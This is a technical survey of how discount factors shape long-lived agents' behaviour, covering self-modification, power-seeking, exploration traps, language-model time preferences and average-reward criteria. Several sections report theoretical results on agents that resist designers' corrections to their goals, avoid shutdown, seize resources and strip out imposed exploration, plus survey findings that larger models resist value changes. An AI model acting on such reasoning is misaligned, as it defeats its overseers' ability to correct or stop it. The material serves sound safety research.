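The discount factor γ determines the size of the total and also affects what one can prove about how a long-lived agent will behave. The main result of Tětek and colleagues, on agents that can rewrite themselves, depends heavily on γ. An agent whose discounted value is almost perfect at the start can turn itself into one that collects nothing.

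### Perfect agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, takes an ordinary action and also chooses the policy that will pick its next action. If it chooses its current policy again, its policy stays the same. The model covers both deliberate edits to the agent's code and accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, which changes its future policy. The agent can make any such change at any step, which overestimates what real machines can do.

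Whether an agent's ability to modify itself does harm depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every position the top score. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future by the utility function it will have by then, makes the change. An "ignorant" agent predicts its future as if its policy could never change, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees how the change would affect its play and judges the outcome by its present utility function. It does not use the bug, because it would then stop trying to win.

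Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would choose worse actions after some possible observation has lower expected value, so an optimal agent adopts a different one. This holds for every γ below 1. However, an agent with the wrong utility function will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

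### A small error that grows

No agent chooses perfectly in a complicated world. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent's initial policy, including all the rewriting it leads to, has an expected discounted total at most ε below the best possible. Tětek and colleagues show that, with discount factor γ, the agent may be losing as much as ε/γ^(t−1) by step t, capped at everything it could still collect.

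1. Let δ be the expected value, as seen from step t, that the agent loses from then on by not going back to its original policy.
2. As seen from step 1, going back would add γ^(t−1)δ to the total. No policy can beat the agent's by more than ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1).
3. The agent can't lose more than the maximum total, so δ is also at most 1/(1 − γ).

The table gives this limit for ε = 0.01.

| γ | Maximum total | Possible loss at step 50 | Possible loss at step 500 | Steps until the agent may lose everything |
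|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7 | 10 | about 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.016 | 1.5 | about 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 | about 11,500 |

An agent can lose this much, apart from a factor of at most γ. Suppose it earns 1 at each step if it works and 0 if it idles. At γ = 0.99, it works for 917 steps and then adopts a policy of idling forever. This lowers its total value, discounted to step 1, by less than 0.01 out of 100, but the value of its future at step 918 falls from 100 to 0.

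The limit applies to the average over possible histories, but a single unlucky history can be much worse. If the first observation has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a red light, an agent with γ = 0.99 can plan to idle forever after a red light and still be within 0.01 of the best total.

An agent can fail in this way without rewriting itself, because an agent with a fixed policy can also work for 917 steps and then stop. Tětek and colleagues draw their contrast with an agent whose decision procedure errs by at most ε in every situation. The agent keeps that procedure and its guarantee if it can't modify itself, but otherwise it may replace the procedure, and then the guarantee holds only at the start. Switching back to the original policy later loses at most ε, provided that policy is still within ε of the best in the new situation, and may recover far more.

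The theorem shows that a good discounted score at the start is no evidence of good behaviour after step 917. It describes worst cases and doesn't predict that a typical agent will decay like this.

### Errors in goals, beliefs and patience

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have the wrong goals, beliefs or discount factor. These agents' losses can be large, but the limit on the loss does not change over time. Each agent is perfect by its own standards, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem it never adopts a policy that it would consider worse.

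If the agent misjudges the value of each step by at most ε, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in total value, because it may overrate one plan by ε per step and underrate a better one by the same amount. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2% of the maximum total for any γ.

Errors in beliefs are much more costly for a patient agent. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, the limit is

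2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent plans with a model whose transition probabilities are off by at most ε = 0.01 in total variation, it loses at most 1.7 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but the bound rises to 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. Careful operation never breaks it, while careless operation has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. At γ = 0.99, careful operation is worth 100 and careless operation about 34, but an agent that believes both carry a 1% risk per step has no reason to be careful.

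Impatience can do just as much harm. Suppose the designers want γ = 0.999 but the agent uses 0.99, which puts about half of its discount weight on the next 69 steps. The agent can choose a reward of 1 per step for those 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 69 steps and then 1 per step forever. It values the first option at 50.02 and the second at 49.98, so it takes the immediate rewards. Under the designers' discount factor, the options are worth about 67 and 933, so the agent's choice loses about 867 out of a possible 1,000.

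For an agent with several of these faults, the limits add up. Tětek and colleagues note that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. A lower γ reduces the loss from false beliefs but increases the loss from impatience.

### The same proof without discounting

Tětek and colleagues don't work out the undiscounted case with a fixed number of steps, but their proof is easy to adapt. Suppose the agent runs for T steps, gives every reward full weight, and starts with a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best.

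1. Let δ be the expected reward that the agent loses from step t onwards by not going back to its original policy.
2. A reward at step t counts fully at step 1, so going back would raise the total by δ. Therefore δ is at most ε.
3. Only T − t + 1 steps are left, so δ can't exceed that number either.

The possible loss no longer grows. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, whether it is at step 1 or step 9,000.

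This seems to be a strong argument for dropping the discount factor, but a fixed ε is much harder to meet without one. Suppose the agent has a small chance of wasting each step, which loses it a reward of 1. To stay within ε = 0.01 of the best total at γ = 0.99, it can waste at most one step in 10,000 on average. Without discounting, it can waste only one in a million in a run of 10,000 steps, and one in 100 billion in a run of a billion steps. The discounted agent could instead ignore everything after step 917, while the undiscounted agent has to be equally reliable throughout.

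A more realistic error allowance is a fixed share of the maximum total. With an error of 1% in a run of 10,000 steps, ε is 100. The agent can then work perfectly for 9,900 steps and do nothing for the last 100, so the guarantee doesn't constrain what it does in the last 1% of the run.

The same rule applies to any summable weights. If the initial error is 1% of the total weight, the agent may lose everything once only 1% of the weight remains.

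| Weight on step k | The agent may lose everything from |
|---|---|
| 1 for 10,000 steps, then 0 | step 9,901 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | step 45 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | step 460 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | step 4,604 |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k + 1)) | step 100 |
| Power, 1/k^1.5 | about step 5,900 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(k(ln k)²) | about step 4 × 10²⁰ |

Dropping the discount factor therefore only moves the weak period to the end of the run, where it does less harm if the designers don't care what happens afterwards. An endless agent with slowly shrinking weights can also postpone the weak period for a very long time, but it has to plan far ahead from the start, so any weakness in its long-range predictions matters more.

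### Patience and power

An agent that plans far ahead also has more reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this precise for environments with finitely many states, each of which carries a fixed reward. They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve many different goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ · average of (best value from this state − reward in this state)

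where the average covers a range of possible reward functions. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. If it can instead stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Power can also depend on γ. If the agent has to return after each visit to the other state, its power is still 2/3 when γ is near 0, because only the next step matters. Near γ = 1 it falls to 7/12, because the agent can spend only half its time in the other state.

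Turner and colleagues prove some results that hold for every γ. If the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, with different states in the same roles, then the first action is at least as good as the second under most reward functions. "Most" means that when the rewards of any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first action as favour the second. But exact copies are rare, since the agent may need more steps to reach one set of options than the other.

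This difficulty largely disappears at γ = 1. The agent then maximises its average reward, which depends on where it ends up and not on how long it takes to get there. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying active usually lets it reach many places to settle. Turner and colleagues prove that policies with the highest average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

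An agent's preference for avoiding shutdown can depend heavily on γ. Suppose an agent can shut down now, or travel for 100 steps without reward and then settle in whichever of nine other states pays the most. Each of the ten final states pays a fixed reward at every step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the nine pays 0.9 on average, and the delay multiplies its value by γ^100, so the chance that the agent prefers to stay active is 0.9 · γ^100. This is about 1 in 42,000 at γ = 0.9, 33% at 0.99 and 81% at 0.999, and it approaches 90% as γ approaches 1.

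Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gives the agent strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment, as the 100-step journey shows. It is only a conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend more broadly to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and that their theorems cover only optimal policies. The results support a presumption about patient agents with arbitrary goals, but they don't measure the danger from any particular system.

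In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that doesn't discount the future. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent use resources from one region to act in others. All sets are finite, the agent eventually stops, and only the final state counts. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but can extract resources there without a lasting loss and use them to achieve a better result than it could without them. They prove that every optimal strategy then takes some action there that yields resources. An agent that cares a little about the region will still extract resources from it if it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

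Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, leaving it permanently disordered, to get a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. If there is enough work to do elsewhere, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. If people lived there, probably nothing they valued about the region would survive.

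When only the final state counts, it makes no difference how slowly an investment produces its returns, but with discounting it does. Suppose building a solar panel uses 1 unit of value now and returns 0.005 per step from the next step onwards. An agent that counts only the final state will build the panel if it has more than 200 steps to run. For a discounting agent with γ = 0.99, the returns are worth about 0.5, so it won't build the panel. With γ = 0.999 they are worth about 5, so it will. A lower γ therefore discourages slow accumulation, but it doesn't discourage the agent from taking a resource that it can seize and use immediately.

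*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore distinguishes short-term power, measured near γ = 0, from long-term power, measured near γ = 1. It also proves that at γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, no other action gives it more power. Waiting keeps every long-term option open, and the delay does not reduce their value. Like the owner of the wine that improves forever, an undiscounted agent has a reason never to lose an option but no reason to hurry.

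### Exploration and fatal traps

An agent can also ruin its future by exploring. If it doesn't know its environment, it has to try different actions, and some may be irreversible. Many theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They consider "asymptotically optimal" agents, for which the gap between the agent's value and the best value still within its reach shrinks to zero in every computable environment. The discount weights must have a finite sum, and the value at each step is expressed as a fraction of the remaining weight, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The standard is lenient, since even an agent in an inescapable trap meets it when nothing better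 is within reach.

Even so, they prove that such an agent will almost certainly either perish or lose the ability to perish. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since someone who can't get anything dangerous, even a pen, can't do much else either. The proof assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever in its real environment. Suppose the agent can press a red button repeatedly.

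1. Suppose the agent presses it only 20 times and then never again.
2. Imagine another environment that is exactly like the real one, except that the 21st press brings the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable if the real one is, and it fits everything the agent will ever observe.
3. In that environment, the agent could always get the maximum value by pressing once more, and never does. The gap doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
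4. The same argument applies to any other number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving n presses is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

The theorem holds for any discount weights with a finite sum, so changing γ doesn't help. The problem comes from requiring the agent to eventually rule out every missed opportunity. In the weaker version of the theorem, the gap has to vanish only on average, but the danger has to remain available in a fixed share of steps.

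AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer justifies the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. At γ = 0.9, the agent should test the uncertain action early on. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets 0, it should never try again, because the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. Another test would be worth at most 0.455 of the maximum discounted reward, while the safe action is worth 0.5.

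A more patient agent explores for longer. By the same calculation, a failed test at step 9 is enough to end exploration when γ = 0.9. The corresponding step is 99 for γ = 0.99 and 999 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, what the agent loses by running one more test becomes negligible compared with an endless reward, and this argument for stopping disappears.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent that can rewrite itself may remove exploration that its designers forced on it. For example, designers might make the agent occasionally act at random, but random actions usually lower expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs.

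Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. For an agent that flies, the mentor might be a trained pilot. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor. It seems sensible to give up the promise of finding every opportunity in return for a reasonable standard of performance.

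The proof for Mentee requires a bounded effective horizon, so it covers geometric weights but not quadratic ones, which make the horizon grow as the agent ages. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the same condition to prove that an agent called Inq is asymptotically optimal, and leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can be.

### Time preferences of language models

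These theorems concern agents whose discount weights are known exactly. Developers don't program a discount curve over years or decades into a language model, but researchers have tried to infer one from models' choices.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. From the choices, the researchers estimated the amount at each delay that was equivalent to $1,000 now for each model, then fitted curves to these estimates. A hyperbolic curve fitted the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential (geometric) curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve tended to fit better for models with greater general ability. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

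A hyperbolic discount curve has an infinite sum, so a model that followed one forever could assign infinite value to the future. Data on delays of up to five years can't show whether a model would do this. Suppose a model weights a delay of t months by 1/(1 + 0.02t). The weights 1/(1 + 0.0175t)^1.1 differ from these by at most half a percentage point over 60 months, which is too little for any realistic experiment of this kind to detect, yet they have a finite sum of about 570.

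*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on future value. A hyperbolic discount curve alone doesn't show this, because it can still fall steeply over the delays that matter. The choices were also about money, whose value may depend on interest, inflation and the risk of not being paid. And because one option was always immediate, the experiment couldn't show whether models abandon their plans as a reward gets closer.

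The same study also found that models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them non-coercive power, with no clear trend as they became more capable. More capable models were more strongly opposed to coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem predicts for a realistic agent. These are stated preferences, however, and the study found no evidence that the models actively resist such changes.

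Other researchers assume the shape of the discount curve before measuring it. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. This method assumes exponential discounting, under which any positive rate gives a finite total, so the finite total is not evidence about the models.

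Models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum three weeks earlier. It switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell from 17 to 16 cents, and mentioned hyperbolic discounting as a common pattern. But a single switch fits exponential discounting at roughly 5% to 7% a week just as well, and the model may have been repeating descriptions of people in its training data.

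Many models may not have a stable discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones of up to about $85. A consistent discounter should be more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted money between a third and an eighth as steeply as people did on a standard questionnaire. The models' fitted hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after about 77 days for people. Reasoning step by step made a small model more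 impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

Another experiment tested whether models respect a deadline. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the key cases, the money had to arrive by a deadline one to five years away, which only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger payment about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

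Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's time preference directly by adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one of its middle layers. This made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times as high. Stronger interventions degraded the model's writing.

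## Long-run averages and undiscounted limits

A discounted agent's behavior can depend heavily on the discount factor γ, and designers often have no principled way to choose it. Some criteria avoid the choice by ranking policies on their rate of reward, the gap between their running totals, or how they compare as γ approaches 1. These criteria use ordinary numbers but allow infinite totals.

### Rates, running totals and γ near 1

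The average reward of a policy is its expected total reward over n steps, divided by n, in the limit as n grows. It can distinguish between many policies whose total rewards are all infinite. A policy that receives a reward of 0.1 at every step has an average of 0.1, while one that receives nothing for k steps and then 1 per step forever has an average of 1, however large k is.

Most of the theory covers stationary policies in finite decision processes, where the long-run average reward always exists. A finite decision process has finitely many states and actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that the expected rewards of a stationary policy in such a process approach a repeating cycle fast enough that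 the deviations from it have a finite sum. This rules out streams such as runs of 1s and 0s that keep doubling in length, whose average never settles.

Under the overtaking criterion, one stream of rewards is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never behind. The first stream is strictly better if the second is not also at least as good as the first. Bowling and colleagues rank endless policies this way. In a slightly more lenient version, a stream also counts as at least as good if it stays behind by an amount that shrinks to zero.

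A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite decision process has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

1. Under a stationary policy, the discounted values of the states solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
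2. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many states and stationary policies, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies change places. A policy that is best just above that value stays best all the way to 1.

The best policy can change several times before that point. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once among three actions, and all rewards end after three steps. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives 0, then 6, then −8. Action C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. A is best for γ below 1/4, B between 1/4 and 1/2, and A again above 1/2, except that C ties with it at exactly 3/4. Only A is Blackwell-optimal, but a designer who solves the problem at γ = 3/4 could end up with C. All three actions have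 an average reward of 0, so average reward doesn't distinguish between them.

Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore ask how close to 1 γ must be before every best policy is Blackwell-optimal. They derive a value of γ that is high enough for any finite decision process with rational rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely conservative. For a process with ten states, whose rewards (between 0 and 1) and probabilities are all multiples of 0.01, this value is within about 10^−952 of 1. The true threshold is often much lower. It is about 0.99004 for the 230-step project that an agent with γ = 0.99 refuses, and about 0.9999977 for a million-step project. A Blackwell-optimal agent accepts both projects.

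### The same streams under each rule

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, apply the same idea to ethics. Each step is now a generation, with welfare u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in one future and v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on in another. They take the discounted sum of the differences,

(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + …

and let γ approach 1. The first future is at least as good if the limit is zero or more. (If the sum keeps swinging, the lowest level it keeps returning to must be zero or more.) Swapping the welfare of two generations never changes the ranking, so the criterion avoids Ramsey's objection that discounting gives later people less weight.

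The table applies each rule to pairs of streams. The column for γ near 1 shows which stream has the higher discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. Blackwell optimality uses this comparison.

| Stream A | Stream B | Average | Overtaking | γ near 1 | Limit of discounted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1… | 0, 1, 1, 1… | tie | A | A | A, by 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0… | 0, 1, 0, 1… | tie | A | A | A, by 1/2 |
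| 1, 0, 1, 0… | 1/4, 1, 0, 1, 0… | tie | no ranking | A | A, by 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0… | 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0… | tie | no ranking | A | tie |
| 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16… | 1 at steps 3, 5, 9, 17… | tie | A | A | tie |
| Doubling runs of 1s and 0s | 0.5 at every step | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |

The lost reward in 0, 1, 1, 1… does not lower the long-run average, because one unit divided by more and more steps shrinks to zero. The other rules all count the loss.

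The running total of the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … minus that of 0, 1, 0, 1, … alternates between 1 and 0. The overtaking criterion ranks the first stream higher because its total is never lower. The discounted difference is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. If the second stream starts with 1/4 instead of 0, the difference in running totals alternates between 3/4 and −1/4, and overtaking gives no ranking. The discounted difference still has a limit, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

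Blackwell's comparison and its counterpart in ethics give different results when the delayed stream starts with 1/2. At γ = 0.99, the undelayed stream's value is higher by about 0.0025. It is higher for every γ below 1, but the difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the two streams tie in the limit.

None of the rules works for a stream whose runs double in length. As γ approaches 1, the stream's discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ keeps swinging between about 0.497 and 0.503, a much narrower range than the average's 1/3 to 2/3. But the gap in the discounted total is this small difference divided by 1 − γ, so it swings between larger and larger gains and losses.

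### Is an alternating future better if it starts well?

Some economists think the futures 1, 0, 1, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 1… should be equally good, since each alternates forever between good and bad generations. Jonsson and Voorneveld point out that this conflicts with two common requirements. One is that a future is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. The other is that putting the same generation in front of two futures doesn't change their order.

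Suppose the two streams, 1, 0, 1, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 1…, were equally good. Putting a 0 in front of each gives 0, 1, 0, 1… and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1…, which must then also be equally good. The first of these is the second original stream, so 1, 0, 1, 0, 1… is as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1…. But these differ only in the first generation, which is better off in 1, 0, 1, 0, 1…, so they can't be equally good.

Jonsson and Voorneveld propose that delaying a stream by one generation leaves it equally good if the new first generation receives the stream's average. To see why for a repeating stream a, b, a, b…, suppose that putting c in front leaves it equally good. Then putting c in front twice also leaves it equally good. The new stream c, c, a, b, a, b… differs from the old one only in its first two places, so c + c must equal a + b, and c is the average. For 1, 0, 1, 0… the average is 1/2, which explains the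 tie in the table.

This principle, together with the requirement about better-off generations and one about comparing welfare differences, determines the ranking of every pair of streams whose difference eventually repeats or has a finite sum, but it doesn't settle every pair. For example, suppose a stream is always 1 except at steps 1, 2–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on, where it is 0. Each gap starts at a factorial and ends just before twice that number. If the stream is delayed by one step with 0.9 as compensation, the loss from the delay swings between 0.75 and 1 as γ approaches 1. The loss is sometimes more than the compensation and sometimes less, so the limit gives no ranking. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that no explicitly described rule can rank every pair of streams if it treats generations equally and always counts an improvement for one of them.

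However, a stationary policy in a finite decision process can't produce such streams, and Jonsson shows that the limit ranks any two streams that stationary policies can produce. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* presents this as important because it covers choices among finitely many options, repeated forever. Jonsson also proves a result about any ranking that counts every improvement, treats all dates equally, agrees with comparisons over long finite periods, and doesn't change when the same rewards are added to both streams or the same first step is put in front of both. If a stationary policy is best under such a ranking, it is also best in the limit of discounted sums. Overtaking meets these conditions, but it may have no best policy, as when an agent has to choose between 1, 0, 1, 0… and 1/4, 1, 0, 1, 0….

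### When the average equals the discounted value

Hutter proves that an agent's average reward over its whole life and the discounted value of its future rewards converge to the same limit, if both have limits. The discounted value at step k is the weighted sum of rewards from that step onwards, divided by the total remaining weight so that it lies between 0 and 1, and its limit is the value it approaches as k grows. The theorem holds for every stream of bounded rewards and all summable weights that never increase.

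The long-run average reward can converge even when the discounted fraction does not. For the reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average converges to 1/2. With a constant discount factor γ, the discounted fraction is 1/(1 + γ) whenever the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) whenever it is 0. At γ = 0.9, it alternates forever between about 0.526 and 0.474.

The opposite can happen with near-harmonic weights. The average over runs that double in length never converges, but the long effective horizon of these weights covers more and more runs as the agent ages, so the discounted fraction converges to 1/2.

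If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the long-run average does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Power weights, including the quadratic ones that Hutter recommends, meet both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

The proof expresses decreasing weights as a sum of flat blocks, each giving equal weight to every step from k to some later step. The discounted value is therefore a mixture of plain averages over these blocks. For quadratic weights, if the average reward up to every late step is within ε of some number, the discounted fraction is within 3ε of it. Geometric weights provide no such guarantee, because their blocks become very short compared with the agent's age.

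The theorem compares two measures of the same stream, so an agent that maximizes one may not maximize the other. An agent with γ = 0.99 keeps its income of 0.1 per step and refuses the 230-step project. Its average and its discounted fraction are both 0.1, as the theorem requires, but it could have had an average of 1 by taking the project.

### Delay and irreversible failure

Rewards over any finite period don't affect a long-run average, so a finite delay leaves it unchanged, but a lasting danger can greatly lower it. In the table, a failed agent earns 0 forever.

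| Policy | Expected total | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle for a billion steps, then earn 1 per step | infinite | 1 |
| Earn 1 per step after a single 1% risk of failure | infinite | 0.99 |
| Earn 1 per step, with a risk of 1/(t + 1)² at step t | infinite | 0.5 |
| Earn 0.001 per step with no risk | infinite | 0.001 |
| Earn 1 per step, with a risk of 1/(t + 1) at step t | infinite | 0 |
| Earn 1 per step, with a one-in-a-billion risk at every step | 1 billion | 0 |

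Neither a billion idle steps nor a billion steps of serious but temporary harm would lower the long-run average. Jonsson calls this the standard criticism of the average. Overtaking and Blackwell optimality avoid it, since both rank earning reward at once above waiting.

A constant risk of irreversible failure at each step, however small, reduces the long-run average reward to zero, because the expected total is finite while the number of steps grows without limit. An agent that maximizes average reward will therefore give up 99.9% of its reward to eliminate a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per step.

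Overtaking and Blackwell optimality also select the safe policy, but it takes about a trillion steps to catch up with the risky one in expected total reward. At γ = 0.99, the risky policy has a value of about 100 and the safe one 0.1. The safe policy ranks higher only when γ is within about 10^−12 of 1.

An agent that maximizes its long-run average income would accept a single 1% risk of losing all future income if success would raise that income from 0.98 to 1 per step forever, because its expected average would rise from 0.98 to 0.99. But it would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing a permanent income for any finite total gain. This second result matches Ng's argument for extreme caution when future welfare is infinite.

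If the agent is unsure of the size of the risk, its long-run average depends on the probability that there is no lasting risk. Suppose a way of working yields a reward of 1 per step, and the agent assigns a 1% chance to it being perfectly safe and a 99% chance to it carrying a one-in-a-billion risk at every step. The average is then 0.01. However, no finite record of safe operation is enough to distinguish zero risk from a sufficiently small one.

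A real machine may have no perfectly safe option. If every policy carries at least some fixed risk of breakdown per step, every long-run average is zero, so the average criterion cannot rank the policies. Blackwell optimality still distinguishes between them because it compares their finite expected totals as γ approaches 1. Slow running would therefore be Blackwell optimal for the machine that can earn slightly more per step by doubling its risk of a breakdown.

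### Why learning proofs need a way back

An agent's ability to learn the policy with the highest average reward in an unknown environment depends on whether it can undo the mistakes it makes while exploring. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) describes the three usual assumptions about this, listed here from strongest to weakest.

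- In an ergodic process, every policy keeps returning to a single group of states, and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle.
- In a communicating process, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy.
- A weakly communicating process may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does.

Under any of these assumptions, the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Suppose recovering from a bad experiment takes 1,000 steps on average, and the agent needs 100 experiments to learn the best policy. The agent loses about 100,000 steps of reward while learning, but this finite loss doesn't lower its long-run average.

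A trap removes this advantage. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example with two states that the agent can never leave once it enters them. One gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. If the agent has to choose between them without knowing which action leads where, no learning method can guarantee the better average, because the agent can find out only by making a choice it can't undo. Choosing at random with equal probability gives an expected average of 1/2, however long the agent runs.

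Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* bounds the loss of an ideal learner. The learner starts with a list of possible environments, gives each a weight, and maximizes its expected reward over a long life. If it gives the true environment a weight of 1%, its loss there, compared with an agent that knows the truth, is at most 100 times the weighted average loss of any other policy across the list. So if some policy's loss per step shrinks to zero in every environment on the list, the learner's does too. Such a policy exists for lists of ergodic decision processes, but not for a list with the two traps, because no policy does well in both versions.

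The real world has traps, such as Hutter's example of losing an arm, which is irreversible. Weak communication allows a permanent failure only if it happens eventually under every policy, as when a machine is bound to break down. Every policy then has an average of zero, so there is nothing to learn. The assumption excludes permanent failures that the agent could avoid forever, which are the ones where a good choice of policy matters most.

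The proofs could instead require less of the agent, as Cohen and colleagues do with Mentee, which only has to match its mentor.

### What algorithms can do

Undiscounted learning needs a different version of Bellman's equation, because the usual one may have no solution at γ = 1. The remedy is to separate the average reward g from a bias b(s), which measures how much better or worse it is to start in state s:

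g + b(s) = the maximum over actions of [immediate reward + expected b at the next state].

With a single state and a reward of 1, this becomes g + b = 1 + b, so g = 1. The value of b doesn't matter here, because only differences in bias between states affect the agent's choices.

Repeated updates still don't shrink the error by a fixed percentage each time, the way they do when γ is below 1. Lee and colleagues use anchoring, which mixes each updated guess with the first one. At update k, the first guess gets a weight of 2/(k + 2) and the updated guess gets the rest. In a known, weakly communicating process, the resulting policy's long-run average is within 4D/(k + 1) of the best, where D measures how much the first guess's error varies across states and actions. If D is 10, about 4,000 updates bring the average within 0.01 of the best.

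Lee and colleagues' main result is for an agent that doesn't know the process and learns from a single run without resets. The agent first acts with some randomness for long enough to leave the temporary states and list those it keeps returning to. It then learns a good policy for the listed states, and finally adjusts that policy to work from the temporary ones too. These are the first guarantees for this setting that need only weak communication. Halving the permitted error requires about 4 times as many steps with one of their methods and 16 times as many with another. An earlier method needed about 256 times as many, and also required stronger assumptions about how the agent explores. One version, for communicating processes, needs no advance knowledge of quantities such as the time it takes to visit every state.

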